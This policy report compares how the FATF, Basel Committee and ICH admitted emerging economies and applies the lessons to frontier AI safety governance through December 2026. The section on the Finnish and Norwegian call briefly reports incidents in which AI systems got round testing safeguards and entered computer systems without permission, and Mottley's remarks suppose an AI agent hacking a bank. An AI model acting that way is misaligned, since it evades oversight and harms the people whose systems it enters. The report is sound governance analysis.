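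None of this gives the trader a right to an account, and the guidance is not binding. CGAP complained that the draft did not explain how to recognise lower risk. For example, the FATF treats small payments as a possible way to fund terrorism, but a bank still needs to know whether they are less dangerous than large ones.

The trader may also struggle to receive money from abroad. At the meeting where it approved the guidance, the FATF also adopted stricter rules on the information that must accompany international payments. After development bodies complained, it made allowances for people without official identity papers or a formal address, but banks may still have trouble verifying their identities.

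Payments under $1,000 have lighter requirements, but CGAP found that large banks don't use this exemption for cross-border payments because national rules differ. The FATF also kept an exemption for card purchases but refused to extend it to instant payments, which many poor people rely on.

### Who pushed for the change

Membership alone doesn't explain the new text. Brazil, Mexico and South Africa had been members for over twenty years before the FATF made the change. The Netherlands, a rich founding member, raised the subject before India had joined.

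The role of Elisa de Anda Madrazo, the FATF's Mexican president from 2024 to 2026, better explains the timing. She had argued for financial inclusion for years and was vice-president from 2020 to 2023, when the FATF began to study the unintended effects of its rules. As president she made inclusion a priority, and CGAP describes the 2025 guidance as one of her presidency's main objectives. But according to RUSI's *A Whole New World for the Financial Action Task Force?*, the work on Recommendation 1 was already under way when she took office. An earlier Mexican presidency ended in 2011, the year of the first guidance, though this may be a coincidence.

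Development bodies supplied many of the ideas. CGAP had long argued that access to an account does little good if people can't use it, and the FATF adopted a similar definition of financial inclusion. CGAP's *FATF Supports Inclusion With Recent Revisions* urged others in the field to answer the 2024 consultation. But the development bodies lost on instant payments because FATF members worried about fraud and other risks they did not yet understand.

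The FATF president probably did the most to turn advice into a requirement in 2025, while development bodies provided much of the content. Membership mattered because only a member's official can become president. The president's influence is hard to confirm because plenaries are closed, and rich members had little reason to object, since simpler checks save their own banks money too. A proposal that cost them more, such as looser rules on instant payments, was harder to get through.

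### Who goes on the grey list

A country with poor results in its evaluation does not go straight onto the grey list. The FATF first reviews it more closely, and in October 2024 the FATF (2024) narrowed the group of countries that get priority for this review. A country must now meet at least one of three conditions:

- It is a member of the FATF.
- The World Bank classes it as high-income, and it has more than two banks.
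- Its financial sector has more than $10 billion in assets, measured by the amount of money in the economy.

Countries on the United Nations list of "least developed countries", the poorest and most vulnerable ones, do not get priority for review unless the FATF agrees that they pose a significant risk. A middle-income country outside the FATF with $6 billion in financial assets will normally escape the review, while a similar country with $12 billion will not. AML Analytics' *New FATF president announces grey list changes for low income countries* reports that members can still list a smaller country if they agree by consensus that it is high-risk. This safeguard is necessary because a place such as Nauru can attract dirty money without having much of a financial sector.

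De Anda Madrazo estimated that the number of countries on the list could fall by 47%. The table shows how many least developed countries were on the list before and after the reform. The June 2026 figures come from FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), and the October figures are the June figures minus the four places FATF removed that month.

| Date | Places on the list | Least developed countries | Share |
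|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 21 | 9 | 43% |
| June 2026 | 22 | 7 | 32% |
| End of October 2026 | 18 | 6 | 33% |

The share has fallen, but the reform may not be the cause. Five of the nine countries, including Senegal and Tanzania, left the list after completing their action plans. Angola joined it in October 2024, and Laos and Nepal in February 2025. All three were evaluated in the previous round, so the old criteria probably applied to them. None of the four places added in 2026 (Kuwait, Papua New Guinea, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Iraq) is a least developed country. The new criteria will be properly tested only when the FATF has evaluated more countries in the round that has just begun.

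Few rich places are on the FATF's grey list. In June 2026 there were four (Bulgaria, Kuwait, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands), and by the end of October only Kuwait and the British Virgin Islands remained. In RUSI's *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024), Tom Keatinge argued that the FATF should also hold international financial centres to higher standards, since they still handle much of the world's illicit money.

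Large countries seem to get easier treatment than small ones. RUSI reports that the United States, Australia and China all scored zero in an FATF review of how far members' laws covered businesses outside finance, such as law firms and estate agents, yet none of them is on the grey list. This fits the prediction drawn from Drezner and Simmons that clubs check small markets more firmly than large ones. Membership alone gives little protection, since South Africa, a member, was on the list from 2023 to 2025 and the new criteria prioritise members for review.

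Being grey-listed may also do less harm than it used to. The FATF does not ask banks to apply extra checks to every customer from a grey-listed country, but British law required this until 30 June 2026. According to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026), automatic extra checks now apply only to countries on the black list, which in October 2026 were Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. British banks must still apply extra checks wherever they judge the risk to be high, but they no longer have to do so for every Kenyan customer. For those customers, the change in British law may matter more than the FATF's new criteria.

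### Guests at the plenary

In October 2024 the FATF also began inviting a few non-members to take part in their own right instead of through a regional body. The first were the Cayman Islands and Senegal, according to The Paypers. Kenya followed, then Nigeria and Jamaica in October 2025, and Barbados, Namibia and Thailand a year later. Kenya was on the grey list while it was a guest.

*FATF's Progress Under President Elisa de Anda Madrazo*, by the GCFFC, an industry coalition against financial crime, credits the president with the idea. Guests can speak in the plenary, working groups and policy discussions, but only members take part in the consensus decisions. This is close to the modest proposal that poorer countries should speak for themselves but not have a veto. Barbados can now make its own case, but only while it is a guest.

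The FATF now has 38 countries and territories as members. Indonesia, an observer in 2019, has since become a full member, but South Africa is still the only African member. The FATF takes two or three guests at a time, so most of the others in its network will wait many years for a turn as a guest.

In June 2026 the FATF (2026) also set up a Global Strategy Group, in which the heads of the regional bodies advise its president. It admitted as an observer the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, a network of central banks and financial regulators from 83 developing economies. The alliance can help countries apply the rules without pushing poor customers out of banks, and it gives development interests a regular place at meetings. There is no public evidence yet that a guest or the new group has changed an FATF text.

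### Russia, India and Pakistan

Admitting more countries also brought more of their conflicts into the clubs. The Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Basel Committee, suspended the Russian central bank's access to its services and meetings in March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine. This may be why Russia stopped reporting its progress on Basel rules.

The FATF suspended Russia on 24 February 2023, exactly a year after the invasion. It said the war ran against its principles, which include protecting the financial system, but did not accuse Russia of breaking the Recommendations. Russia must still apply them and remains a member of its regional body, the Eurasian Group. The suspension was still in force in June 2026, but the FATF has not expelled Russia or put it on either list.

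Russia's veto as a member evidently did not protect it. The FATF can therefore sanction members regardless of how well they follow its rules. But it has less influence over Russia's controls while Russian officials stay away from its meetings.

India has used its seat to press its complaint that Pakistan lets armed groups raise money for attacks on India. Pakistan is not a member and takes part through the Asia-Pacific regional body. The FATF put Pakistan on the grey list in June 2018 and removed it in October 2022. In 2021 India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told members of his party that India had kept Pakistan on the list, and Pakistan's government treated the remark as proof that the process was political.

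Jaishankar may have exaggerated. India could not have listed Pakistan by itself, because the FATF decides by consensus and China, a friend of Pakistan, is also a member. Under the same rule, India could have tried to block Pakistan's removal in 2022, but the removal went ahead.

India raised the matter again at the October 2026 plenary. According to Hindustan Times' *FATF chief* (2026), India complained that Pakistan had failed to act against Masood Azhar, the head of the armed group Jaish-e-Mohammed, whom the United Nations lists as a terrorist. The FATF's president answered that Pakistan was taking measures against terrorist financing. *FATF પ્લેનરીમાં ભારતનો હુમલો* (2026), from the regional Indian newspaper Akila News, reports that several partner countries supported India. The FATF did not put Pakistan back on the list.

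The 2024 reform would not help Pakistan if its next evaluation went badly, because Pakistan is not a least developed country and its financial sector is far larger than $10 billion.

### The British presidency from July 2026

Giles Thomson of the United Kingdom began a two-year term as the FATF's president on 1 July 2026. His main priority is fraud, and the other two are a stronger focus on risk and better sharing of information. The FATF (2026) estimates that people lost nearly $500 billion to scams in 2024–25. The focus on risk includes authorities and firms doing less where risks are lower, so the aim behind the new Recommendation 1 remains, but financial inclusion is no longer a priority in its own right.

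Britain did not make this choice alone. Ministers had agreed in April 2026, while Mexico still held the presidency, to focus on fraud and on applying the rules according to risk (FATF, *Ministerial Declaration of the Financial Action Task Force*, 2026). Vivek Aggarwal of India is vice-president until June 2027, so an emerging economy still holds a senior post. Both de Anda Madrazo and Thomson were vice-president before becoming president.

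At Thomson's first plenary, in October, the FATF took Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the grey list (Newsroom America, *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List*, 2026). It kept Vietnam on the list and warned it about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, 2026). Delegates were also due to discuss evaluations of Mexico and the United States.

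Evaluations in the new round end with a list of improvements that a country should make within three years. If evaluators start listing the removal of needless identity checks, governments will have a much stronger reason to accommodate customers without papers. RUSI has suggested adding experts on financial inclusion to evaluation teams, because they would be more likely to notice such checks.

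## Who coordinates on frontier AI safety, 2023 to December 2026

When the FATF, the Basel Committee and the ICH let in emerging economies, each already had rules that its members had promised to apply. Frontier AI has no such club. The closest is a network of government institutes that test AI models. It has ten members, only one of them a developing country. It has published advice on how to test a model but no rule on how safe a model must be. Larger forums include most of the world's governments but have written no technical rules. In autumn 2026 governments and companies proposed several ways to fill the gap, but they disagreed about who should write the rules.

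### A network of testing institutes

Governments first met to discuss the most capable AI models in November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test AI models at about the same time, and other rich countries followed. In November 2024 the American institute founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

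The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The list was the same in July 2026 as at the start.

After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In a press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), the British government attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and announced that the United Kingdom would coordinate the network.

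The network no longer has "safety" in its name. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, the US standards agency. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence", and it will argue for US interests there. A member with those aims would probably oppose admitting China, however good China's institutes were at testing models.

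### What the members agree on

In February 2026 the network published eight points of agreement, which the UK's AI Security Institute sets out in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they design it, and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat it. They should check their results for errors, report each test separately, and state the main findings in words a non-specialist can follow. Some tests should measure a model at its best and others its performance in ordinary use. Results should include estimates of uncertainty. Evaluators should also consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently from place to place.

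To see why this is useful, suppose two institutes give the same model the same 50 hacking tasks. The first lets it try each task once, and it solves 20, or 40%. The second gives it software tools and several attempts, and it solves 35, or 70%. A minister who saw only the percentages would think the institutes disagreed, when they had measured different things. Even with identical methods, a score of 35 out of 50 has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, so another institute's score of 30 would not contradict it.

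All eight points concern method, which made them fairly easy to accept because nobody had to say what score should stop a company from releasing a model. The equivalent in banking would be an agreement on how to count risk-weighted assets that sets no minimum for capital.

The members also listed five open questions. By July 2026 three institutes had published papers on them, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

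| Open question in February 2026 | Paper by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Should a test start from a theory of how a model could cause harm? | None listed |
| What should evaluators do first when money and time are short? | France: work out which decision the test will inform, and start with light tests |
| What should they publish? | Canada: as much as possible, but not details that would help an attacker |
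| How flexible should templates for reports be? | None listed |
| How should they test a whole AI system, meaning a model with its tools and safeguards? | Singapore: build realistic test conditions, and judge how the system reached a result as well as the result |

Each of these papers gives the views of one institute and does not commit the others. The first question is probably the hardest to settle, because a theory of harm names the dangers that governments should worry about, and members may disagree about those.

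The network finished its first joint guidance in time for a meeting in Seoul that July. It addresses third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for governments and companies. It explains how to choose benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), make results comparable, get the best performance out of a model, and keep records and find errors. AISI's list of these four topics does not include languages, which were one of the eight points in February. The members plan to work next on AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves.

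American officials had a head start on the text. CAISI drew on its earlier measurement work in the San Diego discussions, and NIST noted that the points agreed there reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, such as a draft guide to automated testing recently released for public comment. The joint guidance then built on NIST's document on the subject. We would expect this from Lall's account of banking rules, in which the people who do the early work shape the result. Kenya was a member throughout, but none of the three papers on open questions came from Kenya.

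### No published way in

The ICH has dozens of observers and tells applicants which three guidelines to apply, and the FATF sends a team to a candidate's capital. The network's announcements of December 2025, February 2026 and July 2026 don't mention observers, a test for new members, a way to apply or a voting rule.

India announced an AI safety institute in January 2025 but is still outside the network. Norway, also outside it, has instead pursued cooperation with the UK directly. On 12 November 2026, British and Norwegian ministers signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which commits them to explore closer work between the UK institute and its counterpart, AI Norway. The two would share good practice on testing and knowledge of the abilities and risks of advanced AI. The statement is not legally binding.

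Norway may get much of the benefit of membership this way, though not a role in drafting the guidance. A poorer country would find this harder, because an institute with experienced testers has more reason to sign such a deal with a partner that also has them.

Without an entry rule, the members can admit whomever they like, as the Basel Committee did in 2009. But a government that wants to join can't know what to prepare, and the members can refuse it without giving reasons.

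### Summits and the United Nations

The Bletchley meeting led to a series of summits. In Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises about managing the risks of their models. France held the next summit in Paris in February 2025, with India as co-organiser. The Norwegian government expected about 1,000 participants, according to Regjeringen.no's *Cabinet minister Karianne Tung attends summit on artificial intelligence in Paris*. India held the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, and the network's members arranged to meet there too.

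A summit can produce a declaration or a set of company promises. The host chooses the subjects and guests, and the next host can drop both, so nobody is responsible for checking what came of the promises. Developing countries have had a larger role in the summits than in the network, since India has run one summit and helped run another.

The United Nations created two AI bodies in 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI's effects and risks but do not make policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting open to all governments, and about 170 countries attended the first one in Geneva in July 2026. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, later said 111 of them had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. If both numbers are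 right, nearly two thirds of the governments in Geneva were new to such discussions.

The Dialogue's first session led to a non-binding summary by its co-chairs. Finlay and Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister, helped run the session's work on safety. Their main complaint in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026) is that the panel's scientists and the diplomats work separately, with no formal way for the evidence to reach the negotiations. They want one in place before the next session, in May 2027.

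They also want the UN to set a common safety baseline, drawn from existing texts such as the Seoul commitments, the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and the standards engineers already use. They propose a trust fund, like the one that supports the UN's climate science panel, to pay for poorer governments, researchers and civil society groups to attend. Lack of money has held back the FATF's regional bodies too.

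### China's organisation

China has set up its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), through an agreement that 29 countries signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founding members (*29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). AsiaOne adds Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and counts ten African and twelve Asian signatories (*29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). None of the countries named in the two reports belongs to the testing network.

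WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. Under the agreement, it will promote cooperation on AI and its governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's account mentions no power to write technical standards, test models or check what members do. WAICO could acquire such powers later because, unlike the summits, it will have a permanent headquarters and a formal list of members.

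Brazil, China and Indonesia, emerging economies that were admitted to the Basel Committee and the FATF and still belong to both, have helped to found a separate body for AI. Asian central banks once considered an alternative to the Basel Committee, but it would have had to compete with an established standard, and AI does not have one yet.

Guterres attended the signing, which suggests that the UN does not regard WAICO as a rival. Not all WAICO members regard it as a substitute for working with Western governments. Kazakhstan's president, for example, signed a Finnish and Norwegian appeal two months after the signing.

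### The Finnish and Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, Finland and Norway published an appeal on frontier AI. It responded to several incidents in which AI systems had got round testing safeguards and entered real computer systems without permission. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) makes three requests:

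- Companies should have transparent safety protocols, including compulsory testing before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, report serious incidents to one another, and see that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible, and call states together when models cross a capability threshold, an agreed level of dangerous ability.

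The leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries signed the frontier AI control call at the start, along with the president of the European Commission. The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. By the next day 21 countries had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

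Neither the United States nor China signed at the launch, and their companies build nearly all frontier models. The signatories were therefore asking for compulsory tests of products made mostly by other countries' companies. They can require tests before a model goes on sale in their own markets, though ignoring that requirement could be costly for a company only in a large market like the European Union, not in Moldova. They can't inspect a model that a company in California or Hangzhou is still training.

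Half of the network's ten members signed at the launch: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU (through the Commission). France, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom did not.

Guterres took up the same theme at the UN on 23 September, warning AI competitors against a "race to the bottom on AI safety" (Jamaica Gleaner, *UN chief urges global AI cooperation*, 2026). At the 2026 General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017 (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026).

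### OpenAI's plan for American leadership

OpenAI published a different plan on the same day as the Finnish and Norwegian call. It wanted the United States to lead an international effort to write technical standards for frontier AI, according to The News International's *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts* (2026). The standards would cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own abilities. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for a mechanism to make national and international standards compatible, and for common ways to measure models and report incidents.

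Much of OpenAI's proposal matches the Finnish and Norwegian one, which also includes common standards and shared incident reports, but the two differ on who should be in charge. Under the Finnish and Norwegian proposal, UN members would design the new institution, so Kenya and South Africa would have a say from the beginning. Under OpenAI's, one government would lead and others would presumably join work it had already begun, which is roughly how the testing network started.

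On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with two other American companies, Anthropic and Google, on a standards body of their own. The Straits Times (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, described the model as the American financial regulator that oversees brokers and investment firms. Under that model, an industry writes and enforces rules for its own members. Companies also helped found the ICH, but regulators now have the final say over all its guidelines.

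Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways*, discussed OpenAI's plan alongside talks between the United States and China. Those two governments could together set rules for nearly all frontier models, and every other country would face those rules as an outsider, much as emerging economies did with Basel II.

### The Paris Call

Governments and companies signed a declaration on AI safety and security at a meeting France held in Paris on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the full text and lists the first signatories. These were nine countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The American government again did not sign, though three large American developers did.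 Neither Google nor any Chinese company was on the list.

The signatories promise a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards. They also promise to publish the non-sensitive results of their tests in one format and to build a public collection of testing methods. The declaration gives the testing network the task of making methods and results easier to compare and to use in different regions. Four of the network's ten members had signed, so the other six had not accepted that task through the declaration.

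Companies promise to keep a way to shut down models under their control, even during training, and to disclose known risks. Other promises are weaker. They will support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that allows little outside testing can keep doing so. Their promise to comply strictly with safety standards covers only standards that national authorities have set or recognised, so it adds little in countries that have none.

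*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement. Two weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron suggested a remedy in a video message, arguing that access to markets should depend on accepting the principles. He said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed by then. If the European Union imposed that condition, the declaration would have a stronger enforcement tool than any the Basel Committee has, but the condition would work far less well if Sierra Leone imposed it.

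The United Kingdom wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The G20, which includes the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa, pressed the financial clubs in 2008 to widen their membership.

### What developing countries asked for at Bridgetown

Barbados and the United Nations held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. More than 250 people came from governments, technology companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society, according to the Xinhua report *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026). At the end of the summit, Guterres asked UN members to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot apply these alone.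 He wanted them to finish it within a year. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold members to that deadline.

The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants backed an international effort to keep frontier models under human control. Finland's minister thought the summit had heeded her president's appeal, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

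Several of the requests were for resources. Participants proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI models, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. Computing power would let a small country's scientists test open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It would help them less with the most capable models, many of which run only on their developers' computers and cannot be tested without the company's permission.

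Developing countries also asked for tests in local languages. In a brief released the day before the summit, the UN's scientific panel described AI models as performing far worse, and sometimes less safely, in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles, allAfrica reports. Countries that test models in their own languages can find out where the models fail. They would also be contributing expertise, since an institute in London or Washington has few people who can judge whether an answer in a creole is dangerous. The testing network already accepts the principle of testing in local languages, so it has a practical reason to want more members like Kenya.

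The third demand was for a say in making the rules. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, complained that small states often have no chance to contribute to rules that affect them. She agreed that an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. She also agreed that her government should be able to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and wanted that power to be a condition of sale. A country of fewer than 300,000 people is unlikely to get such a clause from a large AI company on its own, so it has a reason to want the rule in an international framework.

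Most of these requests would not loosen any safety rule, and Mottley's would add one. The developing countries in Bridgetown were asking for more safety rules and the means to use them, whereas the emerging economies that objected to Basel II in 2001 were complaining about a draft that would cost their banks money. This difference may shrink once AI rules impose costs on developing countries' own companies.

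### Which of these bodies writes technical standards

The table shows where each body or proposal stood at the start of December 2026.

| Body or proposal | Who takes part | What it can produce | Technical texts so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing network | Ten members, including the US but not China | Advice on testing | Guidance for evaluators |
| AI summits | Guests of the host country | Declarations, company promises | None |
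| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Assessments of evidence | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | About 170 countries in 2026 | Discussion and a summary | None |
| WAICO | 29 countries, including China but not the US | Cooperation among members | None announced |
| Finnish and Norwegian call | 21 countries and the European Commission by 22 September | Requests to companies and governments | None |
| OpenAI's plan | One company, addressing the US government | A proposal | None |
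| Paris Call | 18 leaders and 11 company heads by 23 November | Voluntary promises | None, but promises common standards |
| Bridgetown summit | Over 250 representatives | A call to action | None |

Only the testing network writes technical texts, and its guidance is not a standard in the Basel Committee's or the ICH's sense. No government has promised to apply it on a timetable, and no reviewer checks whether an institute follows it. It also lets companies release a model whatever the tests find.

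Finlay and Bogantes Zamora point out that engineers have AI standards to work from, issued by NIST and by the International Organization for Standardization, a federation of national standards bodies. CAISI's task is to help industry develop voluntary standards, and the network's guidance builds on NIST's. An evaluator who follows that guidance, whether in Nairobi or in a country with no seat in the network, is therefore already using methods that draw on American work.

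## What the three cases predict for a wider AI safety club

The history of the three clubs suggests six things that would happen if the AI testing network admitted more developing countries. The evidence for them is uneven, and it comes from clubs that already had rules to defend when the newcomers joined, whereas the network has published only advice on testing.

### Six predictions

Core rules would not loosen. The FATF adopted its much stricter text of 2003 with Argentina, Brazil and Mexico already members, and the Basel Committee adopted Basel III when 14 newcomers could have objected. But these newcomers needed everyone else's agreement to lower the existing rules. The network has no limit on what a released model may be able to do. If its members wrote one by consensus, the most reluctant member would set the level, and it might well be a founder. The United States was not among the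 first signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian call, which Kenya and South Africa backed, or of the Paris Call, which Sierra Leone backed.

New members would win extra time and exemptions more often than new rules. China's largest banks got six more years than Western banks to meet the loss-absorption rule, and India joined the FATF with its own deadlines. More cases support this prediction than any other, but that may partly reflect how clubs keep records, since published texts include exemptions but not good arguments made in closed meetings. With AI, developing countries may also want to add to the rules. At Bridgetown they asked for tests in more languages, and Barbados wanted the power to cut off a company's models in an emergency.

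Rules on new subjects would take many years. The Dutch presidency raised financial inclusion at the FATF in 2009, but simpler checks became a requirement only in 2025. The ICH withdrew its guideline for hot climates in 2006 and did not publish a new draft covering them until 2025. These are only two cases, and each was slow for different reasons. The AI network accepted the principle of testing in different languages in February 2026, before any widening. The topics that AISI listed for the joint guidance in July did not include language testing, so the next guidance will be an early sign of whether a subject that matters most to newcomers can stay on the agenda.

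More countries would follow the guidance, but perhaps not because the club had admitted new members. The ICH's newer members have implemented more of its guidelines, but nobody has shown that membership was the reason. Basel I spread around the world while the Basel Committee was still a club of rich countries.

The founders' own failures would become the larger problem. In late 2024 the Basel Committee unanimously repeated that members should apply all of Basel III "consistently and as soon as possible", ABA Banking Journal (2024) reported. Two years later the United States still had no final rules. It had also been late in adopting Basel II, before the committee grew, so widening did not cause the delay. Some newcomers, such as Mexico, were slow as well. For AI the problem would be worse, because American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier models. A safety rule applied by every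 member of the network except the United States would miss most of those models.

Membership would become a weaker sign of quality. After the ICH opened up, the WHO stopped treating membership as a sign that a regulator was strict and began to assess regulators one by one. This prediction rests on a single case. FATF membership does not certify quality, since South Africa spent more than two years on the grey list while it was a member. But a small government that cannot test models itself would be tempted to trust a report from any institute in the network. If the network admitted more members, the government would need to know which institutes were good at testing.

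### Three routes for India, Brazil and Nigeria

None of these three countries belongs to the network. Suppose its members shared a test of hacking ability in which an institute gives a model 50 tasks. If the model solved 30 or more, every member would require extra safeguards before a company could sell it. This test is hypothetical, but the waits in the table come from the clubs' own records.

| Route | Who would qualify | Likely wait | What happens to the test |
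|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation, as at Basel | India and Brazil | Under a year | New members vote on it before they can run it |
| Review, as at the FATF | India, Brazil, perhaps Nigeria | 8 to 43 months | It stays the same, and new members get deadlines for catching up |
| Adoption first, as at the ICH | Any country with a working institute | About two years | New members already run it but must keep up with revisions |

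Invitation is the quickest route. The Basel Committee invited all its new members within about seven months of the G20's request. It chose mostly G20 countries, based on economic weight. By that standard, India and Brazil would qualify but Nigeria would not. The network already includes Kenya, and its members might see no need for a second African country.

Inexperienced testers could cause trouble if members accept one another's clearances. Suppose the British institute sees a model solve 35 tasks, while a new institute with fewer tools sees it solve 20. The gap does no harm if a score of 30 at any institute counts as a warning for everyone. But if one institute's clearance counts for all members, the company can take its model to the weaker institute and then sell it everywhere. A club that admits members by invitation should therefore let any member raise an alarm, but not let one member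 clear a model for the rest.

A review like the FATF's would look at the country first. Reviewers might ask whether the government can legally demand access to a model, whether it has people who can test one, and whether its computers are secure enough to hold the results. The FATF also wants strategically important members, which would favour India and Brazil, and perhaps Nigeria as the most populous country in Africa. Russia and South Africa went from observer to member in about eight months, while India took 43.

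India also joined the FATF with a dated action plan. A similar plan for AI might give Brazil a year to run the hacking test on a model that anyone can download, and two years to pass a law that opens companies' own models to its testers. But the FATF was still reporting on India's plan more than a year after its last deadline, so the network would need to decide in advance how to handle members that miss deadlines.

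If the AI network admitted members the way the ICH does, a country would have to put the network's joint guidance and hacking test into practice before joining. Size would not matter. Nigeria's drug regulator joined the ICH in 2025, while India's is still not a member. India might move faster on AI, since it announced a safety institute in January 2025. Turkey spent about two years as an ICH observer before becoming a member. The same wait would be harder for a candidate for the AI network, because tests of AI models go out of date quickly. If the network revised its hacking test every six months, a candidate that waited two years would have to adopt four versions before it could vote on any of them.

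This route would still suit the network best, because running a test well takes skill, which a government can't gain just by making a commitment. It would also cost a poor country the most before it got anything in return, so it would be fair only if richer members paid for some of the staff and computers. None of the routes would necessarily let China in. China would qualify by size and probably by skill, but the American institute takes part partly to counter authoritarian influence and could object under any entry rule.

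### Where the comparison breaks down

Most countries that joined the clubs had plenty of banks or drug factories of their own, but India, Brazil and Nigeria mostly use frontier models built by American and Chinese companies. Unlike China, which protected its three banks, their governments have no leading developer to protect, so they have one less motive for weakening a rule. They also have little to bargain with, because the network can test a Californian model without Nigeria's help, whereas a loss-absorption rule for global banks would have looked odd without China.

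Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, argue that many developing countries put AI infrastructure, data and computing power ahead of rules of their own. They also think middle powers have become less keen on strict rules because they fear losing access to the best models. A government worried about access might vote with whichever country supplies its chips.

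An exemption from AI safety rules would also endanger people outside the exempt country. When the Financial Stability Board gave China's banks extra time, Chinese depositors and taxpayers carried most of the extra risk. Suppose that ten countries each have a developer about to publish the weights of a dangerous model, the files that let anyone run it. Nine countries test the models and stop them, but the tenth has an exemption, so its developer publishes. Strict rules in nine of ten countries would make nine tenths of a banking system safer, but people in all ten countries could download the tenth model, and nobody could recall it. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that running a model takes much less computing power than creating one, so far more people could use a dangerous model than could build it.

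This undermines Gilligan's argument for letting members promise different things. In his example each country's pollution adds to the total, so a reluctant newcomer that cuts a little helps a little. When model weights can be made public, everyone's safety depends on the most careless country. Members could still safely differ over who runs the tests, who pays, and how soon each country must have its own institute, but not over whether a capable model is tested before its weights become public.

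Some exemptions will be hard to count. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a study whose sample includes Brazil, leaves out defence and national security. Governments often exclude these areas from their AI laws, as the European Union does, and then regulate them through unpublished documents. A club that asked members to list their exemptions would probably get incomplete lists from both founders and newcomers.

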